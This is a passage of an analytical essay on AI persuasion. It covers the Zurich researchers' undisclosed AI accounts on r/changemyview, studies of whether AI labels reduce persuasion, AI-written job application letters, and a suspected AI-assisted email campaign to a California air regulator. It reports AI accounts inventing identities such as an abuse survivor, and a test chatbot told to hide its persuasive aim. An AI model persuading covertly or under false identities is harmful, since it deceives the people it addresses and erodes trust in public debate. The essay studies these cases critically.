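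Dropping more than half the posts could also have inflated the rates, if people were more likely to delete posts when the replies hadn't impressed them. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the 583 dropped posts had produced none, the rate would be 70 in 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human baseline. So the deletions probably can't explain the whole gap.

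The false identities are harder to adjust for when interpreting the delta rates. Edward Bernays, the publicist who wanted doctors to recommend bacon, had to find real doctors. The Zurich accounts could claim any credentials or experience that helped an argument, while honest members could claim only their own. The delta rates therefore reflect both skill in argument and the freedom to invent an identity, and nobody has separated the two effects. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments, so their figures don't show whether false identities earned more deltas.

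*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) offers some evidence from AI replies that were never posted to the forum. Three older AI models answered posts written before 2016, and paid raters compared their replies with human comments that had earned deltas. In 83% of cases, the raters thought the AI's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. But the raters were guessing about someone else's mind, and the trials against champion debaters are stronger evidence of AI's skill.

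A delta is a public gesture under the forum's rules, and the researchers did not later ask posters whether they still held their new opinions. Forum members questioned whether all the posters were human.

The comparison among the AI conditions doesn't have most of these problems. Personal information made no detectable difference, which is consistent with the small benefit in the 2025 trials. The success rate was 17% without it and 18% with it, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, though the neuroscientist David Eagleman treats the rise as a real improvement of a kind that could swing elections. Training a model on the forum's winning comments roughly halved its success. The training may have weakened the model in other ways, but the result doesn't support the idea that copying a community's style helps a persuader.

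We can't tell from this how much the forum's norms contributed, because the researchers did not post similar replies in a forum where people had not asked to be challenged.

### The objections and the researchers' defence

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. In their statement, the moderators said that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments and that they would have refused permission if asked. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments their ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

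Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said it was one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but defended the decision. They said that the posters had asked for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The first point has some merit, because these posters had invited persuasion more clearly than most people who receive it. But they had invited it from people, under rules that excluded undisclosed AI, and they had not agreed to let anyone profile them.

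The moderators questioned whether the deception was necessary, pointing out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method deceives nobody, but it can't fully replace a field experiment because it can't show whether a live poster would change their mind. An expert interviewed in Horizons' *Point of view* accepted that researchers may sometimes do without individual consent if no other method will work and they inform participants afterwards. The expert added that research within a community also needs the consent of whoever has authority over it. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators without alerting individual posters.

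The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities. It initially defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks "minimal", but the researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that the company was doing more to verify that users are human.

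### Changed minds or lost confidence

Eagleman doubts that changing users' minds did any harm. In his view, the AI accounts succeeded because they "simply made better arguments", without spreading disinformation or manipulating emotions. The fake abuse survivor is a clear counterexample, but part of Eagleman's argument still holds. If a poster reconsidered a policy because of an argument that would have been just as sound coming from a person, it's hard to say how the new opinion harmed them. The effect on public opinion was also tiny, at perhaps 70 deltas in the posts the researchers counted.

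Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, saw a different harm. She asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. This harm doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI was. Even if its replies had earned no deltas, members would still have discovered that the counsellor or survivor they were answering might be a program. They might then doubt real survivors too, who could no longer offer their own experience as a reason. Members might also put less effort into their replies if they suspected that only a machine would read them.

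The evidence for this loss is limited. Some of the roughly 1,500 comments on the moderators' announcement discussed trust, but nobody seems to have measured it before and after the scandal. The forum still had about 1.1 million weekly visitors in March 2026, but visitor numbers don't measure whether people argue there with the same confidence.

One Retraction Watch reader replied that the members' trust had been misplaced from the start, which may be partly true. According to the researchers' draft, no member ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, so the members' vigilance did little to enforce the rule. Reddit's checks, which members couldn't see, did more to protect it. The moderators listed 13 accounts that were still active and said that Reddit had already removed the rest for breaking its terms of service. There were 34 accounts in total, so Reddit must have removed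 about 21, though the moderators didn't say whether it had recognised them as AI.

Simon makes a similar argument about whole societies in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He expects AI persuasion to have little effect on elections, because political views are hard to change and messages must compete for attention. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and news organisations will erode trust in them. People could lose confidence if they come to believe that politicians use AI to meddle with elections, even if such meddling hardly ever happens.

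This is a version of the norms account, since the damage comes from what people expect of one another's speech. But Simon considers elected leaders who violate the rule of law a greater danger to democracy than AI. Hidden persuasion also doesn't always reduce trust. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users of the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they trusted the platform about as much as other users did. Unlike the forum's members, these users had not yet learned for certain what had happened.

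### Whether labels reduce persuasion

Labeling a message as AI-written would address the deception, but it may not make the message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (margin of error about 1.8).

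The label did tell many readers something new. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message, while almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that an argument based on facts and expert opinion may be credible whoever writes it. However, they ran the study in July 2024, and calling the model an "expert" could have offset some readers' distrust.

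Some earlier research seems to point the other way. Dönmez and Falenska cite a 2023 study in which people often rated AI's pro-vaccination messages as more persuasive than human ones, unless they were labeled as AI. But someone can give a message a lower rating because AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues warn that such ratings don't necessarily match changes in opinion.

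*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label, which was no meaningful difference. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its goal. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, half the shift without disclosure.

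In this experiment, the plain label gave participants little new information. At least 98% in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Participants who saw the fuller disclosure, which said that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and how, argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered most, and the effect could fade as people get used to such disclosures. It could also be larger outside an experiment, where people could leave after reading the disclosure.

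The chatbot was about equally persuasive in all three groups until participants learned its purpose. That knowledge halved its effect, a reduction larger than the difference between champion debaters and ordinary survey users in the 2026 contest. This is good evidence that persuasive power depends on what listeners know. It supports the norms account only to the extent that a shared expectation, or a law, makes speakers reveal their purpose.

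### What the law requires, and what a label is for

European law mostly requires the kind of disclosure that had no effect. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to be labelled and to name their sponsors, but it doesn't cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose it as a model for disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do.

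California's 2018 bot law is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. The Zurich accounts weren't trying to sell anything or influence votes, so the law probably would not have applied to them.

An AI label can be useful even if it doesn't change how persuasive a comment is. It would let members of r/changemyview decide whether to argue with a program, and it would let moderators enforce the rule they already have. If the label names whoever is responsible, people also know whom to blame for a false claim.

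A label might also affect persuasion in cases these experiments didn't test. The experiments used messages that relied on facts and evidence, which readers can weigh without knowing the author. A story of surviving abuse gives readers a reason only if it happened to the person telling it, so labeling it as AI-written would remove that reason. Gallegos and colleagues likewise expect labels to matter more when AI imitates a personal, human appeal.

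These benefits depend on people being honest about using AI, or on someone catching those who aren't. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules are not enough, and call for independent audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible. The Zurich researchers knew that the forum required disclosure and broke the rule because following it would have ruined their study. A campaign that wanted to hide its AI accounts would have a stronger motive to break it, and no reason to contact the moderators afterwards.

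## Job application letters after AI removed the effort

A job application letter can mislead an employer even if every sentence in it is true, unlike the invented abuse survivors' comments on r/changemyview, which misled people with false claims. Employers have long assumed that an applicant who writes in detail about a job has taken the trouble to study it, and so probably wants it and could do it. If AI wrote the letter, nobody took that trouble. Public argument also relies on shared expectations about what a piece of writing shows, and economists can use records from an online marketplace to measure what happened to this one.

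### How a costly signal works

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an act can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. Suppose a letter improves an applicant's chance of getting a job, and this is worth 100 to them. Writing it would take time and effort worth 40 for a suitable applicant and 120 for an unsuitable one, who would have to learn about the field first. The suitable applicant gains 60 by writing and the unsuitable one would lose 20, so only the suitable one writes. The employer can then infer suitability from the letter without trusting its contents. An act that works this way is a *costly signal*.

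If AI cuts both costs to 5, each applicant gains 95 by writing. Both write, and the employer learns nothing from the letters. The signal works only under this condition:

cost to a suitable applicant < benefit < cost to an unsuitable applicant

Letters can still distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones when AI makes writing easier. If AI halved the effort of writing a page to 20 for the suitable applicant and 60 for the unsuitable one, both would write a one-page letter, but the employer could ask for two pages and restore the old levels of 40 and 120. This remedy fails when the effort becomes equal for both, because the unsuitable applicant will then write any letter that the suitable one will.

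AI might also help the unsuitable applicant more than the suitable one but leave some difference between them. Suppose a page now takes the suitable applicant 30 units of effort and the unsuitable one 45. Two pages would take the unsuitable applicant 90 units, and the job would still be worth that to them, so the employer has to ask for three. The suitable applicant then spends 90 units to show what used to take 40, even though each page takes less effort than before. Vaccari (2026) derives a general version of this result in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, a theoretical paper. In the model in *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), also theoretical, the most able workers buy no AI help and work harder than before to stand out.

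### What employers paid for a tailored letter

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers compete for short jobs by submitting a price and a brief letter. Their data covered about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, near the middle of that period.

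To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model compare letters with the job posts and give each letter 0, 1 or 2 points on nine questions. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details and understood the goal. The other four concerned general quality, such as clear English. Tailoring counted double, and a letter lost all its tailoring points if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. The researchers estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job post and their application.

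Before ChatGPT, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $25.67. Employers valued the tailoring, since general quality made no clear difference. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on each application. But when the same worker spent longer, the letter was usually better tailored, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

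By 2024, the same improvement in score was worth $14.85. The actual decline was steeper than this figure suggests, because scores had become more spread out and the value of each extra point had fallen by almost two-thirds. Letters from an AI tool that the platform introduced in April 2023 scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written letters, those that took more time tended to score lower.

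A letter's score also stopped predicting a five-star result, even though scores varied more than before. The time a worker had spent still predicted a five-star result, but employers could no longer see that effort in the letter.

These results come from comparing two periods, so other changes could have contributed. The average job attracted 63 applications in the later period, up from 29, and employers may have read each one less carefully.

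### Simulated losses and observed ones

*Making Talk Cheap* simulates a job market in which application letters reveal nothing and employers have to rely on price, reputation and other visible facts. Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to estimate workers' abilities and the pay they needed to make a job worthwhile. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, which counted against them when employers relied more on price, and their reputations revealed little of their ability.

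Average wages in the simulation were 5% lower. LeadDev, a technology trade publication, reported that wages on the platform had already fallen, but the simulation doesn't show that.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked for actual changes in the same marketplace, using more than 5 million letters from January to September 2023 for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by how much a letter shared distinctive words with the job post. After the platform launched its AI tool, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and a job offer disappeared.

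Employers gave tailoring about 36% less weight even in letters that workers had written without the tool, so workers who did the tailoring themselves benefited less from it. Employers also gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation on the platform when choosing whom to contact. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs, price bids or wages.

The simulated fall in wages therefore did not appear in the first five months. Employers still learned something from letters in that period, but the simulation assumed they learned nothing. The shift in hiring from more able to less able workers remains untested, because the hiring rate could stay the same while different people got the jobs.

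Two groups of researchers have tested the idea outside Freelancer.com. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran an experiment in 2024 in which 137 students at Dutch universities each wrote an application letter to one of four large companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but recruiters were no keener to interview the students who had used it. It had mostly improved standard passages such as the introduction, while recruiters cared more about the applicant's motivation.

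*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments from 2023. Participants wrote job applications or business pitches in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. People with hiring or investing experience judged which writers were experts. Their errors rose by 4% to 9% when writers could use ChatGPT, and they became more willing to pay for other evidence, such as background checks. But for writers from countries where English isn't a main language, ChatGPT made the judgements more accurate, because it helped experts more than non-experts. This fits the condition for a costly signal, which depends on how writers differ rather than on how hard writing is.

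### Why better letters persuaded less

These results test the two accounts of AI persuasion fairly directly. On Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, workers with the highest-scoring letters won jobs nearly four times as often as the average applicant. In 2024, the highest-scoring letters did no better than the rest. A letter could still score just as well on Galdin and Silbert's measure, but employers no longer drew the same conclusion from it. A more persuasive writing system would probably not have restored their confidence, since AI was already writing letters far above the old standard. AI only had to match what a worker could write in two minutes to break the convention.

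AI's skill at writing did cause all this, as a defender of the power account could reply, but the letters became less persuasive as the writing improved. The norms account is also incomplete. Employers' expectations lasted only while they were roughly accurate, and they were accurate because tailoring a letter took effort. That effort was the underlying cause, and neither account includes it. The case shows that a technology can change a norm without persuading anyone to give it up.

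### Messages that prove someone thought

Application letters can serve as what Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, call *mental proof*, an observable act that gives others good grounds to believe something about the mind of the person who performs it. In their account, the act can be either a costly signal or a proof of knowledge, something a person could hardly do without the knowledge in question.

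A sincere apology shows that the offender understands the offence and values the relationship. To describe accurately what went wrong and whom it hurt, the offender has to understand it, and someone who doesn't value the relationship would be unlikely to make that effort. An apology fails if it gets the offence wrong or looks effortless. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite a 2023 experiment in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the offender had relied heavily on AI to write it. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar did not have this effect.

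The theory also applies to groups. If many people separately take the trouble to say what they believe, observers can infer that the belief is widespread. People can use AI to fake this evidence as long as observers don't suspect it. Once observers do, Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect them to discount sincere statements too, much as employers discounted letters that workers had written themselves. Officials who receive mass letters face this problem, as a California air regulator did when it received letters sent with the help of AI.

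People with few other ways to earn trust would lose most. A thoughtful email from an unknown student in a poor country might once have persuaded a busy professor to help, while a student at a famous university could rely on its name. But judging people by the effort they put into a letter can also be unfair. Someone who is good at a job but writes slowly in a second language has to work longer on the same letter, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that losing a signal sometimes leaves people better off. Even before AI, people could present someone else's effort as their own, as wealthy Athenians did when they recited speeches they had paid others to write.

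### Why persuasive arguments are hard to find

Wojtowicz has also written the best theoretical case for expecting AI to make persuaders stronger. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, imagines a persuader who knows a set of facts and may reveal any selection of them. The problem is to find a selection that satisfies

P(claim | selected facts) ≥ *p*

where *p* is how confident the listener must become. The difficulty is that each fact can change the meaning of the others. A suspect's fingerprints on a door look incriminating until the jury hears that she works in the building. The persuader can't simply score the facts one at a time and choose the best, and the number of possible selections doubles with each additional fact. Twenty facts allow about a million selections, and forty allow about a trillion.

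Wojtowicz proves that this problem is *NP-complete*. This means that anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but most computer scientists believe no method can always find one quickly. A listener can therefore follow an argument they would never have found themselves, which helps explain why people are open to persuasion even when all the facts are public. It also explains why lawyers and advertisers have needed so much skilled labour. If AI makes the search easier, whoever has the best AI gains an advantage, as the power account predicts.

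The proof concerns the hardest cases, which are hard for machines too. A persuader may need only a good selection of facts. The model also assumes that listeners are trusting and update on the facts presented without asking what the persuader left out. Jurors know that each lawyer chooses evidence that helps their own side, and they can allow for it. Even here, the effect of an argument depends partly on what people expect of the speaker.

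The two theories make opposite predictions about what happens when AI makes thinking easier, because they concern different reasons to believe a message. Messages become more persuasive if readers are convinced by the facts and how they fit together, but readers lose their reason to believe a message if that reason was that somebody must have thought hard about it. An application letter can supply both kinds of reason, and employers on Freelancer.com had paid mainly for evidence of effort.

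### Can debate survive when anyone can sound convincing?

According to Columbia Business School, Nataliya Wright, who co-wrote *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, thinks its findings matter in any field that involves both persuasion and expertise, including politics. The experiments didn't test political argument, but some commentators have drawn a similar conclusion about it.

Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal wrote that seeing a language model produce a cogent-sounding case for almost any position had left him "cynical about human debate and discourse". He concluded that debate is almost entirely a game played within language, with no tie to the world. *Who is arguing for?*, a reply in the magazine The Argument, conceded that good writing no longer shows good thinking, but said that Weisenthal had mistaken the purpose of debate. Debaters rarely convert each other, and are trying to convince a silent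 audience that watches each argument meet the best available objection. If AI makes everyone's prose sound cogent, this audience will have to judge the arguments themselves, and weak arguments will improve.

Weisenthal's conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model's ability to argue either side shows only that sounding cogent is a poor guide to being right, which Gorgias's defense of Helen of Troy had already shown. That ability doesn't show that both cases would hold up equally well under questioning. AI has removed a shortcut that let readers judge the thought behind an argument by the quality of its prose.

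Readers of The Argument raised better objections in the comments. One said that AI-written prose makes flaws harder to find. When people argued in their own words, someone who read several exchanges could see which points each side struggled to answer. Two polished AI-written arguments tend not to address each other's points, and each seems right while one is reading it. Another reader pointed out that people have to decide what deserves their attention before they read it. Careful readers may still recognise a bad argument, but it now takes them longer.

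The hiring data support the second reader's point. When AI made well-tailored letters easy to write, employers relied less on the text and more on reputation. Readers of political argument may similarly favour writers they already know, which would make it harder for an unknown writer with a good argument to find readers.

But Wojtowicz's result gives the magazine's reply some support that the magazine didn't claim. A reader usually can't work out which facts a persuader has left out, but can quickly see their importance once an opponent supplies them. Opponents can also use AI to search for those facts. This helps only if the opponent can reply to the same audience and the audience stays to listen. In the trials where AI beat champion debaters, participants heard one side and couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The Argument's optimism is therefore reasonable for courtrooms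 and formal debates, which guarantee a reply, but much less so for private conversations with a chatbot.

### What could replace effort

Reputation is the replacement that employers on Freelancer.com actually chose. It is difficult to fake quickly, but newcomers have none.

Disclosure can restore some of a letter's value. In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed students' letters to 401 recruiters, who could not tell better than chance which students had been allowed to use AI. Once the recruiters knew, they rated the best human-written letters more highly and were more likely to invite the students who wrote them to the next stage. Labels matter more here than for policy arguments because a letter is supposed to show something about its author, but they still depend on applicants being honest or someone checking.

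Employers can also ask for evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised trial of the work. Galdin and Silbert suggest short initial contracts, so that employers can learn about workers on the job. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) proposes tests that forbid AI, and cites research in which stronger and weaker applicants chose differently between a human and an AI evaluator, so the choice itself was informative. But in Vaccari's model, requiring employers to check more can leave them knowing less, because the company selling AI assistance may respond by selling to weaker applicants instead of stronger ones.

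In public debate, the closest equivalent to a supervised trial is answering questions in person. Someone reading out an AI-written speech may not be able to explain it, and a questioner can ask things the speaker didn't prepare for. Giving up an evening to attend a hearing can also show that a person cares, but it's a reliable sign only if attending is easier for people who care more. Attending is harder for a parent without childcare or a worker on a night shift, however much they care, while a paid lobbyist earns money by being there.

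## AI-assisted letters to a California air regulator

In June 2025, the board of a Southern California air regulator held a six-hour public hearing on a proposal, with speakers who had given up part of their Friday to comment. It had also received more than 20,000 emails opposing the proposal through CiviClick, a platform for letter-writing campaigns. Each email took very little effort to send, and three of the supposed senders later said they knew nothing about theirs. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five.

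### The proposal and the vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, the smoggiest region in the United States. Its staff had spent about two years on rules to reduce smog-forming gases from household furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have required zero-emission models, mainly electric heat pumps, to make up 30% of each manufacturer's sales in 2027 and 90% by 2036. According to the Los Angeles Times' *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge* (2025), manufacturers would have paid $50 to $100 for each gas appliance sold within the targets and $250 to $500 for each one beyond them. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Opponents called the rules a ban, although people could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price.

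South Coast AQMD's online log of comment letters shows how much the campaign changed the totals. From late December 2024 until the vote, the log lists batches containing about 26,400 letters against the rules and 5,900 in favour. Two batches account for 23,700 of the opposing letters: 9,331 on 13 March and 14,369 on 3 June, three days before the vote. The log has no record of which platform sent them, but no other opposing batch had more than 650 letters, so most of CiviClick's messages were almost certainly in these two. Without them, supporters' letters would have outnumbered opponents' by about two to one. Supporters had organised too. *Tell SoCal regulators*, for example, is the environmental group Earthjustice's appeal for letters in favour.

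After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7–4 to consider weaker options and sent the matter back to a committee, as Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported.

### The evidence on authorship

Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, described the campaign in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. He said he needed "real emails from real voters" and that CiviClick guaranteed results and met its targets early in two rounds. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said the company contacted more than half a million people from its database and sent personalised messages instead of form letters.

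In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of that investigation, reports that district staff had become suspicious of the volume because most agenda items attract only a handful of comments. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, adds that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

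Staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails to ask whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch from so few replies.

It was right, because even if the five were a random sample of everyone named, three denials would be compatible with a true share of unauthorised messages anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because they had chosen to answer. Someone whose name a stranger had used may have been more likely to reply than someone who had willingly sent an email, but invented senders could never reply. Some of those who denied sending a message may also have clicked a button and forgotten. Among the 172 people contacted, the number who had not sent a message could be anything from 3 to 170.

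The replies therefore cast doubt on Klink's description of the emails, but they don't show that most were fake. Later accounts made stronger claims. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes a coalition of local governments as saying that "many" people hadn't known about their messages and that Klink had used AI tools to generate them.

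Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers AI to personalise messages. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district found the language and metadata of the emails suspect but did not conclude that AI had written them. The personalised text does little to show whether AI was used, because ordinary software can also vary a template.

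Whether the named person agreed to the message matters more than whether AI wrote it. A resident who asks a chatbot to phrase a complaint still has a complaint, but the board learns nothing about a person from a letter forged in their name, even if a human wrote it.

Klink has not said who paid for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra's subsidiary Southern California Gas (SoCalGas) opposed the rules, but these ties don't show that Sempra funded the campaign. Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun.

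Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick about a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, at least ten people denied sending emails about air-quality rules through another platform, Speak4. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a business group had paid for at least 85 such letters, and that the regulator's staff later recommended delaying a rule on water heaters by a year. Green doesn't show that the letters caused the delay. But if few people normally write to a regulator, an organiser may not need thousands of letters to create an impression of public anger.

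### Letters as a head count

None of the emails had to persuade a board member that the rules were bad. An official who receives a letter can infer that the writer cares about the issue, and that other people feel the same but haven't written. The reasoning amounts to a simple estimate:

number of objectors = letters received ÷ share of objectors who write

An organised campaign raises the share of objectors who write, so the usual ratio of letters to objectors no longer applies. If one objector in a hundred writes, five letters imply 500 objectors, and 20,000 letters would imply two million, more than a tenth of the district's population. CiviClick's 20,000 messages came from an audience of half a million, a response rate of about 4%. Even if every message was genuine, the senders made up only about 0.1% of residents. Nobody knows how many supporters an equally well-funded campaign on the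 other side would have found.

Here the costly-signal problem applies to the total number of letters instead of any one letter. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, asked, if AI makes commenting effortless, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

The norm here was the board's expectation that a large number of letters reflects widespread feeling. Better-written letters would probably have added little, since their number was what mattered. A defender of the power account can reply that, unless the letters were forged, somebody still had to persuade residents to send them. If the emails were genuine, an appeal that won over 8% of recipients would have doubled the total. Money also mattered, because it paid for contacting half a million people. Clevinger named lack of funding and planning as the main reason such campaigns fail.

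### Did the letters change votes?

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the decision, though they did not vote on it. Klink, promoting the campaign in a sponsored article, said that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), by an observer who favoured the rules, recalls that many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes. One, Carlos Rodriguez, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". He might have learned this from emails, from neighbours or at public meetings.

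Board members gave other reasons too:

- **Cost.** One opponent, V. Manuel Perez, said the rules would have been a financial burden on homeowners and small businesses, in a statement titled Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025).
- **Legal risk.** The day before the vote, the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board passed the rules. LAist reported that some members cited this threat as a reason to vote no.

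SoCalGas and appliance manufacturers had also lobbied for months. Takemura reports that SoCalGas and its allies urged mayors and other officials to testify and pass local resolutions against the rules. Klink claimed that nearly 40 local governments had opposed the rules. This pressure may have mattered more than the emails, because most board members are city and county politicians who deal with these officials regularly.

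The votes listed in Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) suggest that local politics also mattered. Six of the seven opponents held office in the three counties outside Los Angeles County and may have been against the rules from the start. But Klink said he had targeted two of those counties, so the letters may also have affected the votes.

Clevinger said that the campaign had won by one vote. But if one opponent of the rules had switched sides, the result would have been a 6–6 tie. Two would have had to switch to give the rules a majority. There is no direct evidence that the emails changed any votes. Records of members' positions before the first large batch arrived in March would be much better evidence than their later statements.

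The letters could also have made a decision easier to defend, even if they changed no votes. In E&E News' *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods*, an environmental campaigner argues that comments prompted by an industry group gave federal regulators "political cover" for approving what the industry wanted. Members of the air board later appealed to public opinion in a similar way. The Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* credits the rules' defeat to more than 250 people who spoke against them, but the Los Angeles Times put the total at about 250 participants, including many supporters of the rules.

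### Federal rules and the comment counter

US federal agencies work under a different norm. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to take comments on proposed rules, and they must answer significant objections even if only one person raises them. But Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both worked on public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, often publishes one representative letter in place of thousands of identical ones.

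Federal agencies can therefore go ahead with a plan that a large majority of comments oppose. *Comment Deluge Shows Opposition to Nixing Endangerment Finding* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that the EPA received more than 300,000 comments in 2025 on its plan to revoke its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The EPA revoked the finding in February 2026. This norm makes forged letters less useful, but it also means genuine mass opposition may change nothing.

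The number of comments still matters outside the agencies, because journalists use it to measure public interest. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate it on regulations.gov, where most federal agencies collect comments. A commenter who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total without checking it. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised one proposal's total from 310 to over a million by the next day.

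The flaw had probably already misled the public. Reporters said that a proposal on federal grants had attracted 500,000 comments, but the site had published only 164,654. Marcum and Haddad also found a maintenance order for a single aircraft model that showed 656,575 comments received but only four published. They couldn't prove that anyone had inflated that total, but they could think of no other explanation.

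The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and rewrote the description of the count six days later. It did not correct the old totals. Exploiting this flaw required only typing a number into a form, without AI or any letters.

Mass forgery also predates current AI. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Marcum and Paine attribute most of them to a bot scheme. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake and that both sides had produced millions of them. Language models have since made it easy to word each letter differently, which makes forgeries harder to spot, but crude copies were already enough to make the 2017 total meaningless.

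### What the remedies cost honest participants

Identity checks would prevent some forgeries. The air district is considering a secure comment portal and a way to verify that each sender is human. A message asking people to confirm their comments would have alerted the three residents who denied sending theirs, if the platform had given the district their real addresses. But discarding every unconfirmed comment might have thrown out many honest letters, since only two of the 172 people the district contacted in its inquiry confirmed theirs.

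Planning Magazine's experts suggest a less intrusive check, asking for a postcode. That would stop careless forgers but not a company with a database of residents. Stronger checks would deter people who fear a data leak or don't want an employer or landlord to know their views. California's law on local public meetings allows people to comment under an alias. Identity checks also wouldn't affect a campaign that persuades real people to click a button.

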